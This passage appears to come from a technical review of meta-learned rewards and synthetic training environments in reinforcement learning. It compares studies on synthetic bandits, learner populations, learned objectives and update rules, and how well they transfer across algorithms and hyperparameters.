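In HalfCheetah, the two non-potential variants produced good agents fastest, but the agents' returns levelled off at about 3,000, the threshold at which the search counts the task as solved. The search's score penalizes a return ten points below that threshold as much as 1,000 extra training steps, but gives no credit for returns above it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that this is why the rewards did not push agents further.

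The two variants that levelled off are also the two that can change which policy is best. A non-potential reward can make running at a moderate speed the best policy, whereas adding a true potential to the task reward keeps the fastest run best. Varying the learners would not have fixed this, because every learner's score would have had the same cap, and a reward that took all of them to 3,000 and no further would have looked perfect. The researchers also tried scoring by the area under the learning curve, which gives credit for returns above the threshold if training continues past it. They report that this generally gave similar results across the tasks, but do not discuss whether it removed the plateau.

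### Why rewards might overfit less than whole environments

Ferreira and colleagues did not test why reward networks seemed to overfit less than synthetic environments. One possible reason is that the real task supplies the states. Actions then have their true consequences whatever the learner's hyperparameters, and the network cannot produce false state transitions that happen to suit one learner. Training a network that generated the states but kept the task's own reward would help to test this, but the researchers did not do so.

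Varied hyperparameters may also have brought no gain because a reward network has less freedom than a synthetic environment. In CartPole, a synthetic environment outputs four state variables and a reward, while a reward network outputs a single number. This explanation is also untested, since all four reward network variants have one output.

The additive variants keep the task reward and the exclusive variants drop it, so comparing them gives some evidence on whether keeping it helps. The exclusive potential variant failed more often, but this is a poor test because a potential alone ranks no policy above another. The non-potential pair is a fairer comparison. In Cliff Walking, the task reward helped to mark the route, while in HalfCheetah both variants trained agents quickly and stopped at the same return. These results concern how well a reward works, not how much it depends on one learner's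 hyperparameters. Ferreira and colleagues report no overfitting to hyperparameters for reward networks in general, including those without the task reward, which is evidence against the task reward being the main reason for the lack of overfitting.

The comparison with synthetic environments has other weaknesses. CartPole is the only task the two sets of experiments share. The reward networks had a quarter as many rounds in which to overfit. The scores, the stopping rules and the direction of the learning rate change also differed.

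## Synthetic bandits trained with several algorithms

Liesen and colleagues mixed several algorithms in the learner population, as Ferreira and colleagues had proposed, and also shortened the synthetic episodes to a single step. Either change could improve transfer, and the experiments don't fully separate their effects.

### Why the episodes shrank to one step

The researchers started with the earlier design, in which a network generates the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, and added a second network that turns random numbers into starting states. In most tasks, more than 80% of the episodes in the resulting environments ended after one step, although the researchers had not planned this. They then limited all episodes to one step, which makes an environment a contextual bandit, and the environments trained agents about as well as before. Pendulum, the task of swinging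 up and balancing a pole, was a partial exception, as some searches ended with lower scores, although the best did as well as without the limit.

Learned starting states make such short episodes possible. In the earlier design, every episode began in one of the real task's starting states, so one-step episodes would have taught a CartPole agent only how to handle a nearly upright pole. An outer loop that controls the starting states can put the learner into any state that matters. Liesen and colleagues think this is why their method needed learned starting states in MountainCar, where a learner would otherwise have to pass through many generated states before getting near the goal. Long episodes also often caused numerical overflow, because the network's output became its next input.

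Using a mix of learners may also have contributed. A one-step episode has the same return for every discount factor, so an outer loop that has to work for several discount factors might favour one-step episodes. The researchers did not repeat the search with a single learner, so this is a guess.

### A bandit for every decision process

Liesen and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a task in which actions have delayed effects by training on a contextual bandit, despite the bandit's simplicity. For any decision process M, there is a contextual bandit B such that every policy that is optimal in B is also optimal in M.

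The proof constructs the bandit. B has the same states and actions as M, its starting states are those that an optimal policy visits in M, and its reward is

R_B(s, a) = Q*(s, a)

where Q*(s, a) is the return in M from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy in B picks the action with the highest immediate reward. That action also has the highest Q*, so it is the action an optimal policy takes in M.

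An invented example is a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.8. In state 1, the agent can stop and earn a reward of 1, or go to state 2 for no reward. In state 2, it can stop and earn 5, or return to state 1 for no reward.

| State | Action | Reward in the task | Reward in the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Go to state 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Finish | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Return to state 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

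The bandit gives a reward of 4 for going to state 2 because the reward of 5 available there is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 one step earlier. An agent that considers only the immediate reward learns to go to state 2 and then finish, which is the best policy for the task.

The proof has a small gap when two actions are equally good. Suppose that stopping in state 1 also earns 4. An optimal policy that always stops never visits state 2, so a bandit built from the states it visits never starts in state 2. A policy that keeps moving between states 1 and 2 is optimal in that bandit but earns nothing in the task. The theorem still holds, because a bandit that can start in every state closes the gap. Rewarding only the action that the chosen optimal policy takes also works, and Liesen and colleagues list this as an alternative construction.

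The central idea is older. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, add a guess h of each state's optimal value to the reward and shorten the agent's horizon to match:

reward: r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]  discount factor: λγ

At λ = 0 the agent faces a contextual bandit, and if h is the true optimal value, the reward equals Q*. Cheng and colleagues explain that a perfect potential doesn't achieve the same result because it leaves the discount factor unchanged, so the algorithm still estimates long-term consequences that the reward already includes.

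Their method raises λ during training, which gradually returns the agent to its original task and removes the influence of a bad guess. A new learner in a synthetic bandit never trains on the real task, so it has no comparable way to recover from a wrong reward.

The theorem also doesn't promise that agents learn quickly. Liesen and colleagues tried a bandit for Pendulum whose rewards were an expert agent's Q-values, much as in the proof, and it trained agents poorly. They suggest this is because the Q-values of similar actions differ very little compared with their size. If one action is worth 100.0 and another 100.1, a network that estimates values to within 1 will often rank them wrongly. Rewarding actions for being close to the expert's choice worked about as well as the learned reward.

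Both of these rewards would have nearly the same best actions if the expert's Q-values were exact. The outer loop can therefore select, from many rewards with the same optimal policy, one that its learners learn from easily. This makes fast training possible, but the selected reward may suit some learners better than others.

The choice of starting states also mattered in Pendulum. When the researchers replaced the learned starting states with states from an expert's episodes, agents did not learn the task within 10,000 steps. The learned states covered much more of the state space than the expert's, which followed a few narrow paths.

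### Settings that no longer matter

One-step episodes remove some of the differences between learners. A bandit has no next state, so the Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α r

and the discount factor γ disappears. In the two-state task, an agent with a discount factor of 0.1 would stop at once for a reward of 1, because it would value the 5 in state 2 at only 0.5. In the bandit, the same agent learns to go.

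DDPG and TD3 become almost the same algorithm. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, which introduced TD3, give the values y that each algorithm's critic learns to predict:

DDPG: y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′))

TD3: y = r + γ min [ Q′₁(s′, π′(s′) + ε), Q′₂(s′, π′(s′) + ε) ]

Q′ and π′ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the policy, called target networks, and ε is small random noise. In a bandit, both targets reduce to y = r. TD3's second critic, its noise and the target networks then have no effect, and the main remaining difference is that TD3 updates its policy less often. DQN and DDQN differ only in how they value the next state, so they are identical here.

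The same reasoning applies to many of the hyperparameters that Liesen and colleagues varied.

| Algorithm | Still matter in a bandit | No effect in a bandit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learning rate, limit on policy change, randomness bonus, weight of the critic's error | Discount factor, how far credit spreads over time |
| SAC | Learning rate, target level of randomness | Discount factor, speed of the target networks |
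| DQN and DDQN | Learning rate, final rate of random actions | Discount factor, choice between DQN and DDQN |
| DDPG | Learning rate, exploration noise | Discount factor, speed of the target networks |
| TD3 | Learning rate, exploration noise | Discount factor, speed of the target networks, size and limit of the target noise |

Half of the 24 entries have no effect. A bandit is therefore robust to these settings whatever learners the outer loop used.

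The states that a learner trains on no longer depend on its behaviour either. A learner that explores little and one that explores a lot get starting states from the same distribution, and differ only in the actions they try. The learner still has to find the right actions by trying several, unlike a policy trained on the datasets of Lupu and colleagues.

### Averaging over algorithms and rotating them

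The learner population consists of PPO, SAC, DQN and DDQN for tasks with discrete actions, and PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3 for tasks with continuous actions. Liesen and colleagues say they sample random combinations of algorithm and hyperparameters, but their settings show a more regular scheme.

On the small control tasks, the outer loop trains learners in each candidate bandit with every algorithm and uses their mean return as the designer's score. The choice between DQN and DDQN counts as a hyperparameter, so the mean for discrete actions covers three algorithms. The hyperparameters come from grids, most of which have five values. For example, learning rates range from 0.0001 to 0.01 and discount factors from 0.8 to 1.

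Brax, a physics simulator, provides harder tasks in which simulated bodies have to run, hop, swim or stand up. To limit computation, the outer loop for these tasks uses only one algorithm per generation, rotating through the four. The hyperparameters also stay fixed, with a learning rate of 0.005 for every algorithm, so the bandits for these tasks come from a less varied search than those for the easiest tasks.

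DDPG and TD3 are nearly the same algorithm in a bandit, so the four algorithms amount to about three different learners, with DDPG and TD3 together getting half the weight. PPO accounts for a quarter of the average on small continuous tasks and is used in a quarter of the generations on Brax.

Every learner used the same network architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 units, because the software trains many learners in parallel on a graphics processor, which requires them all to have the same memory layout and sequence of operations. For the same reason, every learner trained for 10,000 steps, which leaves the search open to the same budget exploit as in the two-step illustration.

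Mixing algorithms also did not stop the outer loop from settling on poor behaviour that all of them could learn. In Brax tasks that require walking or hopping, the first searches scored agents over full episodes of 1,000 steps, and agents trained on the bandits soon learned to balance without moving forward. The researchers solved this by starting with episodes of 100 steps and gradually lengthening them to 1,000, which favoured movement early in the search.

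### What the ablation separates

To measure the benefit of varied hyperparameters, Liesen and colleagues made a second set of bandits with one fixed setting per algorithm. They trained agents with randomly drawn hyperparameters in each set and on the real tasks, for 10,000 steps each, and scored them all on the real tasks. Agents trained in the fixed-setting bandits were much more robust to changes in hyperparameters than agents trained on the real tasks. Varying the hyperparameters during the search improved robustness further.

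The settings with no effect explain part of the first result. A low discount factor can ruin an agent on the real task but has no effect in a bandit, so even a bandit made for one setting has an advantage. The further improvement must come from settings that still matter, such as the learning rate, and is better evidence that varied learners help. Ferreira and colleagues varied the same kind of settings, and their synthetic environments made with fixed hyperparameters did badly. The fixed-setting bandits may have done better largely because they are bandits, but the mixture of algorithms could also explain much of the difference, since these bandits still had to suit several algorithms.

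A more important omission is that Liesen and colleagues did not make a bandit with DQN alone and train PPO in it, or the reverse. They credit the sampling of algorithms with broad generalisation, but they show only that bandits made with several algorithms work for several algorithms. It is unclear how much worse a bandit made with one algorithm would do. The difference could be small, because learners become so alike in a bandit.

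The scoring method also hides some failures. Each result is the interquartile mean of the scores of 20 trained agents, which leaves out the five best and the five worst. A learner that failed in a fifth of its runs could still get an excellent score.

### Learners outside the search

The researchers then trained agents unlike any in the learner population. One group had a single hidden layer of 512 units instead of two layers of 64, and another used the swish activation function instead of tanh. Neither change hurt performance. Both groups still used the algorithms from the search, so these tests are fairly mild.

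Neuroevolution was a harder test because it shares little with the learners in the search beyond the use of a reward. It trains the policy network with an evolution strategy, without a critic or gradients through the network. It also worked well in the bandits.

The last test uses no learner. In each state of the real task, the researchers searched for the action with the highest synthetic reward and took it. They tried every action when actions were discrete and used gradient ascent on the reward when they were continuous. This is the optimal policy for the synthetic bandit, and it also performed well on the real tasks.

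This is the strongest check against learner-specific exploits because they depend on the difference between where a learner ends up and where the reward is highest. In the two-step illustration, a bandit with one state, the optimal policy would go straight to the false peak at 4/3 and reveal the error. It would also reveal a peak shifted to compensate for a 10,000-step budget, which no test on learners with that budget could do.

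The check is also demanding because it applies the reward in every state the policy reaches, including states that were rare in the bandit. It is practical only because the episodes last one step. Finding the optimal policy of a synthetic environment with long episodes would require either planning through the generated states or training a learner, and training a learner would bring back that learner's peculiarities.

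A good result means the reward's best actions are right, but it doesn't mean that every learner finds them. In the illustration, the s = 0.25 learner still reached only 0.556 with a reward that had its peak at exactly 1 and k = 4/3. Something similar happens in the published bandits. *Synthetic Gymnax*, the page where the researchers released them, lists returns on the real tasks for agents with random hyperparameters. The last column below gives the original paper's return for a SAC agent trained on the real task.

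| Task | PPO | SAC | DQN | DDPG | TD3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | – | – | 500 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −85 | −83 | – | – | −77 |
| MountainCar | −182 | −170 | −118 | – | – | −118 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 67 | 91 | – | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −205 | −188 | – | −164 | −169 | −137 |

PPO scores lowest in three of the five tasks. In MountainCarContinuous, DDPG, TD3 and the bandit's optimal policy all do well, so the reward is highest in roughly the right places, and PPO falls short because it doesn't reach them.

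Liesen and colleagues write that the bandit consistently trains PPO agents for MountainCar, which PPO never manages on the real task. An agent that never reaches the goal scores −200. If PPO's successful episodes took as long as DQN's average, its score of −182 would mean that only about one in five episodes succeeded. That is better than complete failure, but "consistently" overstates it.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced PPO's update objective with a small neural network and trained the network so that agents using it would do well in the Pendulum bandit. The resulting objective trained agents on real Pendulum faster than PPO's own and did about as well as PPO's on Hopper, a much harder task, even though the search could have found an objective that exploited the bandit's flaws. An objective found by searching on real Pendulum gave similar results.

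### Differences between algorithms on Brax

The Brax results depend more on the learner. Agents in the bandits trained for 10,000 steps, while agents on the real tasks trained for about five million steps, with hyperparameters tuned for each algorithm and task.

| Algorithm | Hopper, bandit | Hopper, real task | HalfCheetah, bandit | HalfCheetah, real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 854 | 2,522 | 1,657 | 3,487 |
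| SAC | 2,739 | 3,119 | 5,810 | 7,736 |
| DDPG | 3,012 | 1,536 | 6,162 | 3,263 |
| TD3 | 2,985 | 3,326 | 6,556 | 13,214 |

On Hopper, SAC and TD3 agents trained on the synthetic bandit scored about 90% as much as agents trained on the real task with the same algorithm. DDPG agents scored nearly twice as much as their real-task counterparts, while PPO agents scored only 34% as much. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 75% for SAC, 50% for TD3, 189% for DDPG and 48% for PPO.

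As expected, DDPG and TD3 got very similar scores in the bandits, although their scores on the real tasks differ by factors of two and four. DDPG's apparent gain is therefore due in large part to its weak results on the real tasks, which depend heavily on implementation. Fujimoto and colleagues found that changing DDPG's architecture and hyperparameters raised its score on an older version of HalfCheetah from 3,306 to 8,577.

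PPO's low scores need similarly careful interpretation, because PPO often does worse than the other algorithms on the real tasks too. The next table gives PPO's score as a percentage of the best algorithm's score in the same column.

| Task | Trained in the bandit | Trained on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28% | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | 25% | 26% |
| Walker2d | 65% | 44% |
| Swimmer | 95% | 24% |
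| HumanoidStandup | 63% | 61% |

Hopper is the only task where PPO is much further behind in the bandit than on the real task. On HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, PPO is about as far behind in both, and on the other two tasks the gap is smaller in the bandit. The Hopper bandit is therefore the clearest case of an environment that suits some of the algorithms it was trained with much better than others.

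On Walker2d, SAC, DDPG and TD3 agents trained in the bandit scored between 1,304 and 1,323, whereas SAC and TD3 agents trained on the real task scored over 4,000. The similarity of the bandit-trained agents' scores suggests that all three algorithms learned much the same mediocre way of walking from the bandit. Adding more algorithms to the population would not necessarily improve the bandit.

### Does the 10,000-step budget hold PPO back?

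PPO makes less use of each training step than the other Brax learners do. It collects 500 steps at a time, so it gets only 20 rounds of training, and it limits how far the policy can move in each round. Under the listed settings, it makes 2,000 gradient updates and uses each experience ten times. SAC and DDPG make about 9,000 updates and reuse stored experience far more.

They also learn in a way that suits a bandit. Their critics only have to fit the reward, which is a smooth function of the state and action, and the critic's slope then shows how to improve each action. PPO learns only from the rewards of the actions it tried, though it might catch up with a longer training budget.

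The number of updates can't be the whole explanation. In MountainCar, DQN makes only about 900 updates and uses about as much data per run as PPO, but DQN scored −118 and PPO scored −182. In the Swimmer bandit, PPO came within 5% of the best algorithm with the same budget it had in Hopper. The fixed learning rate may be another cause, since the PPO agents tuned for the real Hopper task used a rate 20 times lower.

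The outer loop also selected the Hopper bandit for what agents learn in 10,000 steps, and PPO agents were among them. A bandit that taught PPO faster might exist, but changes that helped PPO had to compete with changes that helped three other algorithms, two of them nearly identical. Rotating the algorithms between generations, with large outer steps, could also have undone PPO's gains whenever another algorithm was in use.

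It would help to settle the question to train PPO in the Hopper bandit for much longer and to run that bandit's optimal policy on the real task. Liesen and colleagues report the second check only for the small control tasks. If the optimal policy scored about 3,000 and PPO kept improving, the limited training budget would explain PPO's low score. If PPO levelled off near 850, some other feature of the reward would have to be unsuitable for PPO.

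### Computing cost and later work

A search took from under an hour to 24 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs, with most of the small tasks near the lower end and Pendulum and the Brax tasks near the upper end. For a task like HalfCheetah, the outer loop trained 256 agents in each of 2,000 generations, or 512,000 in total. Based on the listed episode lengths, testing these agents took up to about 4.5 billion steps on the real task, roughly 900 times as many as training one agent directly on it. The researchers acknowledge that a bandit is worth the computation only if it is then used to train a great many agents, as in their search for a new PPO objective.

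*Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (Wilhelm and Ventura, 2025) further reduces the training of a new agent, to one gradient step on a small set of labelled states. The outer loop that produces this set uses meta-gradients instead of an evolution strategy. For the Atari game Centipede, the outer loop took about nine times as long as training one PPO agent, and each new agent then trained in 0.18 seconds.

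They drew new initial weights throughout the search but kept the same architecture and initialization scheme. They then changed the architecture and the scheme in turn. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 500, for CartPole and for a version in which the cart moves in two dimensions.

| Policy network | CartPole | Two-dimensional version |
|---|---|---|
| As in the search | 500 | 365 |
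| Random width | 500 | 443 |
| Random number of layers | 500 | 415 |
| Larger initial weights | 238 | 16 |
| Different scheme for drawing weights | 258 | 77 |

The datasets transferred very well to new widths and depths, but they failed with initial weights drawn differently. The original scheme makes the last layer's weights very small, so every policy in the search started with almost no preference between actions. Larger weights give a policy definite preferences, which a single gradient step has to overcome. The scale of the weights can't be the only cause of the failure, because the different scheme in the last row kept the original scale settings.

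Random initial weights can therefore be less varied than they seem if they all come from one narrow distribution. Learners in a bandit make hundreds or thousands of updates, so they have more time to recover from an unusual start, but Liesen and colleagues did not test such starts. Wilhelm and Ventura suggest using more architectures during the search but leave that to future work.

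## How many learners the outer loop needs, and what they cost

Covering more architectures or algorithms usually means training more learners. The few researchers who have tested or chosen the number of learners mostly searched for something broader than a reward. In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) searched for an objective function, the quantity that a learner's policy updates minimise. A learned reward is a special case of a learned objective, in which a fixed formula turns the rewards into updates. The paper's method, MetaGenRL, normally trains 20 agents at once and improves a single objective that they all share.

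### Twenty agents with one objective

Each agent has a policy with weights φ, a critic Q and a store of past experience. The shared objective L is a recurrent network with parameters α. It goes through a stretch of experience backwards and computes a number from the rewards, actions and value estimates. Each agent updates its policy with a step of size λ on this objective:

φ′ = φ − λ ∂L/∂φ

The critic then estimates the value of the new policy's actions, and the chain rule gives the effect of α on that estimate:

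g = ∂Q(s, π(s; φ′))/∂α

The outer loop sums g over all agents and moves α in the direction that raises the critics' estimates, which stand in for the designer's score. The outer loop can therefore improve the objective before any agent has finished training. A search used 12 million steps, 600,000 per agent. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues ran an evolution strategy that trains new agents to score each objective, and after a billion steps it had not found a good objective for a lunar landing task.

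The researchers also tried smaller populations and found that training was less stable with fewer agents. They concluded that MetaGenRL needs at least 20. This figure is rough because they ran only one search per population size. They also measured the returns of the agents in the search, not of new agents trained on the finished objective, so the ablation does not test transfer.

All the agents had policies with three layers of 350 units and the same learning rates. They differed only in their initial weights, their experience and, in some searches, their environment. Kirsch and colleagues wanted 20 agents for diversity, but 20 agents of exactly the same kind would also have made the search more stable.

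### Noise and coverage

A short calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that a learner of kind h gives the outer loop a gradient m(h) plus independent random noise with variance σ². Let d² be the variance of m(h) across the learner population. The outer loop needs the average of m(h) over the whole population, and estimates it from N learners. The expected squared error is

all N learners of one randomly chosen kind: σ²/N + d²

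each learner's kind drawn separately: (σ² + d²)/N

The table gives the error for σ² = 16 and d² = 1.

| Learners | All of one kind | Kinds drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 1.40 | 0.43 |
| 960 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Going from one learner to 20 removes most of the error in both columns. But if the learners are all of one kind, the error never falls below 1, no matter how many the outer loop trains. A more stable search is therefore not evidence that the learners cover the differences that matter.

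In the two-step illustration, the reward k = 1, b = 4/3 takes the s = 0.5 learner exactly to the target. If the designer's score is minus the squared distance from 1, this learner's gradient with respect to b is zero. Averaging over a thousand noisy copies of this learner only gives a more precise estimate of that zero, so the false peak stays. The s = 1 learner lands at 4/3 and has a gradient of −2/3. With equal numbers of both learners, the average gradient is −1/3, so the outer loop starts to lower the peak.

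Rotating through learners with small outer steps provides coverage without many learners at once, because coverage depends on the distribution the learners come from. The number of learners per step determines the noise, but a smaller outer step averages that noise over more rounds, so the figure of 20 agents may not apply to another search.

### More agents and more environments

Kirsch and colleagues expected more agents and environments to help with unseen tasks. They tested this on Hopper, which they had left out of these searches.

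| Environments in the search | Agents | Return on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | 20 | 2,717 |
| Lunar landing, HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,363 |
| Lunar landing, HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant | 40 | 2,452 |

The larger searches did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The researchers suggest that the objective was too simple, since it does not receive the states and cannot easily distinguish environments, or that the method's settings needed retuning. The first 20 agents may also have already removed most of the noise. The extra agents had the same architecture and settings, so they added little coverage of different learners.

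The agents can also be too similar in how far they have trained. In the lunar landing search, the agents learned the task early, so the outer loop then improved the objective using mostly policies that had already learned it. When the researchers tested the objective at several points in one search, later versions were worse at training new agents. They suspect that the objective had become less suited to beginners. Adding more agents at the same stage of training would not have fixed this. The researchers suggest keeping policies from earlier in training in the population or stopping the search early.

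### Choosing the best settings for each environment

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained 960 learners in parallel to find a complete update rule, the learned policy gradient, which specifies what an agent should predict as well as how to change its policy. In nine of the 15 small environments, the learners were tables trained with plain gradient steps, and in the other six they were neural networks trained with Adam. This population was more varied than MetaGenRL's, but learners in a given environment always had the same architecture, so the benefits of varied learners are hard to separate from those of varied environments.

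The researchers looked for the best learning rates instead of covering a range. The rule outputs a number that sets how strongly to change an action's probability, and the learning rate multiplies the resulting update. If the learning rate is too high in one environment and too low in another, the gradient from the first pushes the rule's outputs down and the gradient from the second pushes them up. The rule does not receive the environment's identity as an input, so it cannot lower its outputs in one and raise them in the other.

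The researchers therefore chose two settings separately for each environment E: the learning rate and the weight of the prediction update. With c for these settings, η for the rule's parameters and G for the final return, the outer loop maximises

J(η) = average over E of [ max over c of the expected G ]

This is the best-case criterion that Singh and colleagues applied to their grid of settings. At the start of each lifetime, a bandit algorithm (here a method for choosing settings, not a synthetic environment) picks c with a probability proportional to

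exp[ (R + 0.2/√n) / 0.1 ]

R is the average final return over the last ten lifetimes with those settings in that environment, and n is the number of lifetimes so far. The term with n makes settings with few trials more likely to be picked. Once two settings have both had many trials, the one whose average return is 0.4 higher gets picked about 55 times as often.

With fixed settings, the search was very unstable and did worse on the training environments. The bandit algorithm can lower d² in the variance calculation by choosing learners whose gradients conflict less. This makes the search more stable but narrows its coverage, because settings that do badly soon become rare. The finished rule may therefore work poorly with those settings, so a designer has to choose suitable ones for each new use.

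For Atari, Oh and colleagues tried three values of each setting, chose the best using two games and applied them to all 57. The resulting agents used a larger network than any in the search and beat human scores in 14 games. The rule's design helps this transfer because its inputs include the probability of the chosen action but not the observation or the action itself.

### Hundreds of agents

The successor to this rule came from a much larger search. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describes a large population of agents, each in its own environment. One shared network supplies the update rule for all the agents, and the software can handle hundreds of them in parallel. The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 added two more collections of environments. The discovered rule also worked for agents with many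 more parameters and much more data than those in the search.

The researchers report that the rule improved with more numerous, diverse and complex environments, and with more total experience. This is evidence for using varied environments, but it doesn't show how much varied learners would add.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the Disco103 search took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. The 2020 search took 24 hours on 16 cores, so the later one used 320 times as many core-hours, on newer chips. Gaspard repeated the procedure on a small scale, with 32 agents learning 16 randomly generated games, which took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule trained agents better than the untrained rule did on all 26 test games, but DQN did better than the resulting rule on most of them.

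Gaspard's agents all had the same network but varied in age. Each agent lived for 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps, with probabilities in the ratio 8:4:2:1, before a new agent replaced it. The average lifetime is about 253,000 steps, so roughly 40% of all training steps fall within an agent's first 100,000. The search therefore kept training beginners, unlike the lunar landing search, and used about 700 agents in total. Gaspard also capped the size of each agent's gradient before combining the updates, which reduces noise but also limits the influence of an unusual learner that needs a large change.

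Meta-gradient searches need a lot of memory as well as time. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual calculation stores intermediate results for every learner update it goes back through. Memory use therefore grows with the number of updates, and also with the number of learners that share a chip. The paper's method reorders the calculation to avoid storing some of these results, which cut memory use by up to 95% and running time by up to 25% while still computing the exact gradient. The 2025 search used this technique.

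A designer could use the saved memory for more learners, which reduces noise, or to backpropagate through more updates of each one, which reduces the bias towards rewards that take effect within a few updates. But in MetaGenRL, going back through three updates instead of one slightly increased the variation between test runs, and going back through five hurt performance.

### Which learners to add

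Jackson, Jiang and colleagues separately tested the effects of the number and choice of training environments in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023). They trained the learned policy gradient on random sets of grid worlds and tested it on simplified Atari games. Larger sets gave better results, but five handcrafted worlds beat 64 random ones. Their software reduced the search time to three hours on one GPU.

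The researchers then picked the worlds in which agents using the learned rule fell furthest behind agents using A2C. Training on these worlds worked better than training on random ones for every set size, though the advantage shrank as the sets grew.

An outer loop could choose learners in a similar way, by favouring those that do worse with the learned reward than with the task reward. If it instead picked the learners with the lowest scores, it would use much of the computation on learners whose settings are so poor that they fail with any reward.

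### Saving computation with an inherited policy

Usaratniwart and colleagues shortened training by starting each learner from an already trained policy. Their method, GERS, trains the first PPO agent for 30 million steps and each of up to 6,000 later copies for only 81,920. A full search takes about 520 million steps. Training every copy from scratch for 30 million steps would take 180 billion, about 350 times as many.

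The 60 copies in each round start with the same policy and critic and use the same PPO settings, so they are not a varied learner population. Each candidate reward gets only one copy, so its score depends partly on luck in a single training run. The researchers test all the candidates in a round from the same 100 random seeds, which makes the comparison fairer by removing some of the noise without adding learners.

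Passing on only the most successful copy of the policy ties the reward to one line of policies, because the outer loop scores each candidate reward only on the policy that starts the round. A reward could score best in a late round by correcting a fault in the current policy, such as leaning too far forward, and be useless or harmful to a policy without that fault. Such a reward would be a learner-specific exploit that depends on the learner's training history. Zheng and colleagues used a single algorithm in their search, but they guarded against this by starting every lifetime from a random policy.

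Usaratniwart and colleagues found that the search never settled on a narrow range of rewards. They blame the short PPO runs, which can rank the candidates wrongly. The changing starting policy may also make the search harder, since a reward that suits one round's policy may not suit the next.

The stated aim of GERS is transfer across environments, and it varies the environments. The outer loop scores each copy in 25 versions of the task with altered physics and receives only the total returns. The final product is a policy for new versions of the task, so the reward does not need to work for training other agents. Testing whether the reward is reusable would require training new, randomly initialized policies on the final reward, ideally with other algorithms too.

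Even with inherited policies, the computation required limited the experiments to five trials per task. GERS had higher average returns than the original PPO agent on all four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. With five trials per method, the rank test used cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.0079, even if every GERS run beats every PPO run. Two tasks reached that minimum. A sixth trial of each method would have lowered the minimum to about 0.002.

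## Why the best reward differs between learners

A search that covers many learners must still choose one reward for all of them, and in the two-step illustration this kept the s = 0.5 learner from getting a perfect score. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, give a general reason to expect such losses. A reward can make up for an agent's limits, and agents have different limits. They recommend giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's, and argue that the right goals depend directly on its limits.

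### Rewards for agents with limits

Their first experiment uses a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer's score is the rate at which the bird eats worms. The bird learns a model of the grid and picks the action with the best total reward over the next d steps. Reaching a worm can require planning eight steps ahead. If d is smaller and the bird is rewarded only for eating, it often finds all its actions equally good and moves at random.

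Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird has neglected:

R = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. They searched for the best weights β₁ and β₂ separately for every planning depth from 0 to 9.

At depth 0 the bird acted at random whatever the reward, so no bonus could help. At intermediate depths the bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. From depth 8 onwards, a bird with the plain reward for eating already acted optimally, so the bonus made no difference. The researchers expect this pattern with other kinds of limit too.

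They did not test one reward at several planning depths, and a shared reward might have worked almost as well as a separate one for each depth. When no worm is within planning range, only the bonus affects the bird's choice, so a tiny β₂ works as well as a large one. A tiny bonus would hardly change the route of a bird that can plan all the way to the worm.

Other limits seem to need larger corrections. In three more experiments, the agents could plan any number of steps ahead but had poor information about the world. The table gives worms eaten per step.

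| Agent's limit | Task reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a worm only when on top of it | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two dark cells apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Has a model that cannot represent the wind from a fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The comparison agent in the first row remembers where it has already looked. In the other two rows, it takes the best route around the trouble spot.

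In the first row, the agent with the task reward did far worse than one moving at random, which scored 0.0060. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating, so the bonus did much more than break ties. In the other two rows, the best reward penalised the agent for entering places where its model predicted badly. With the task reward, the agent in the dark room kept going in and out on the same side because its model wrongly predicted that it might come out on the other.

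The reward found for the dark room also worked well with the fan, scoring 0.0782. This is transfer between tasks for the same agent, but the researchers did not try one agent's reward on an agent with a different limit.

Different learners can share a best reward, as in their last experiment. They trained Q-learning agents on Acrobot, with value estimates that divided the state space coarsely or finely. At every resolution, the best reward was close to the height of the arm's tip minus 0.1. This reward helped all the agents except those with the coarsest estimates.

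### When a reward model teaches one language model better than another

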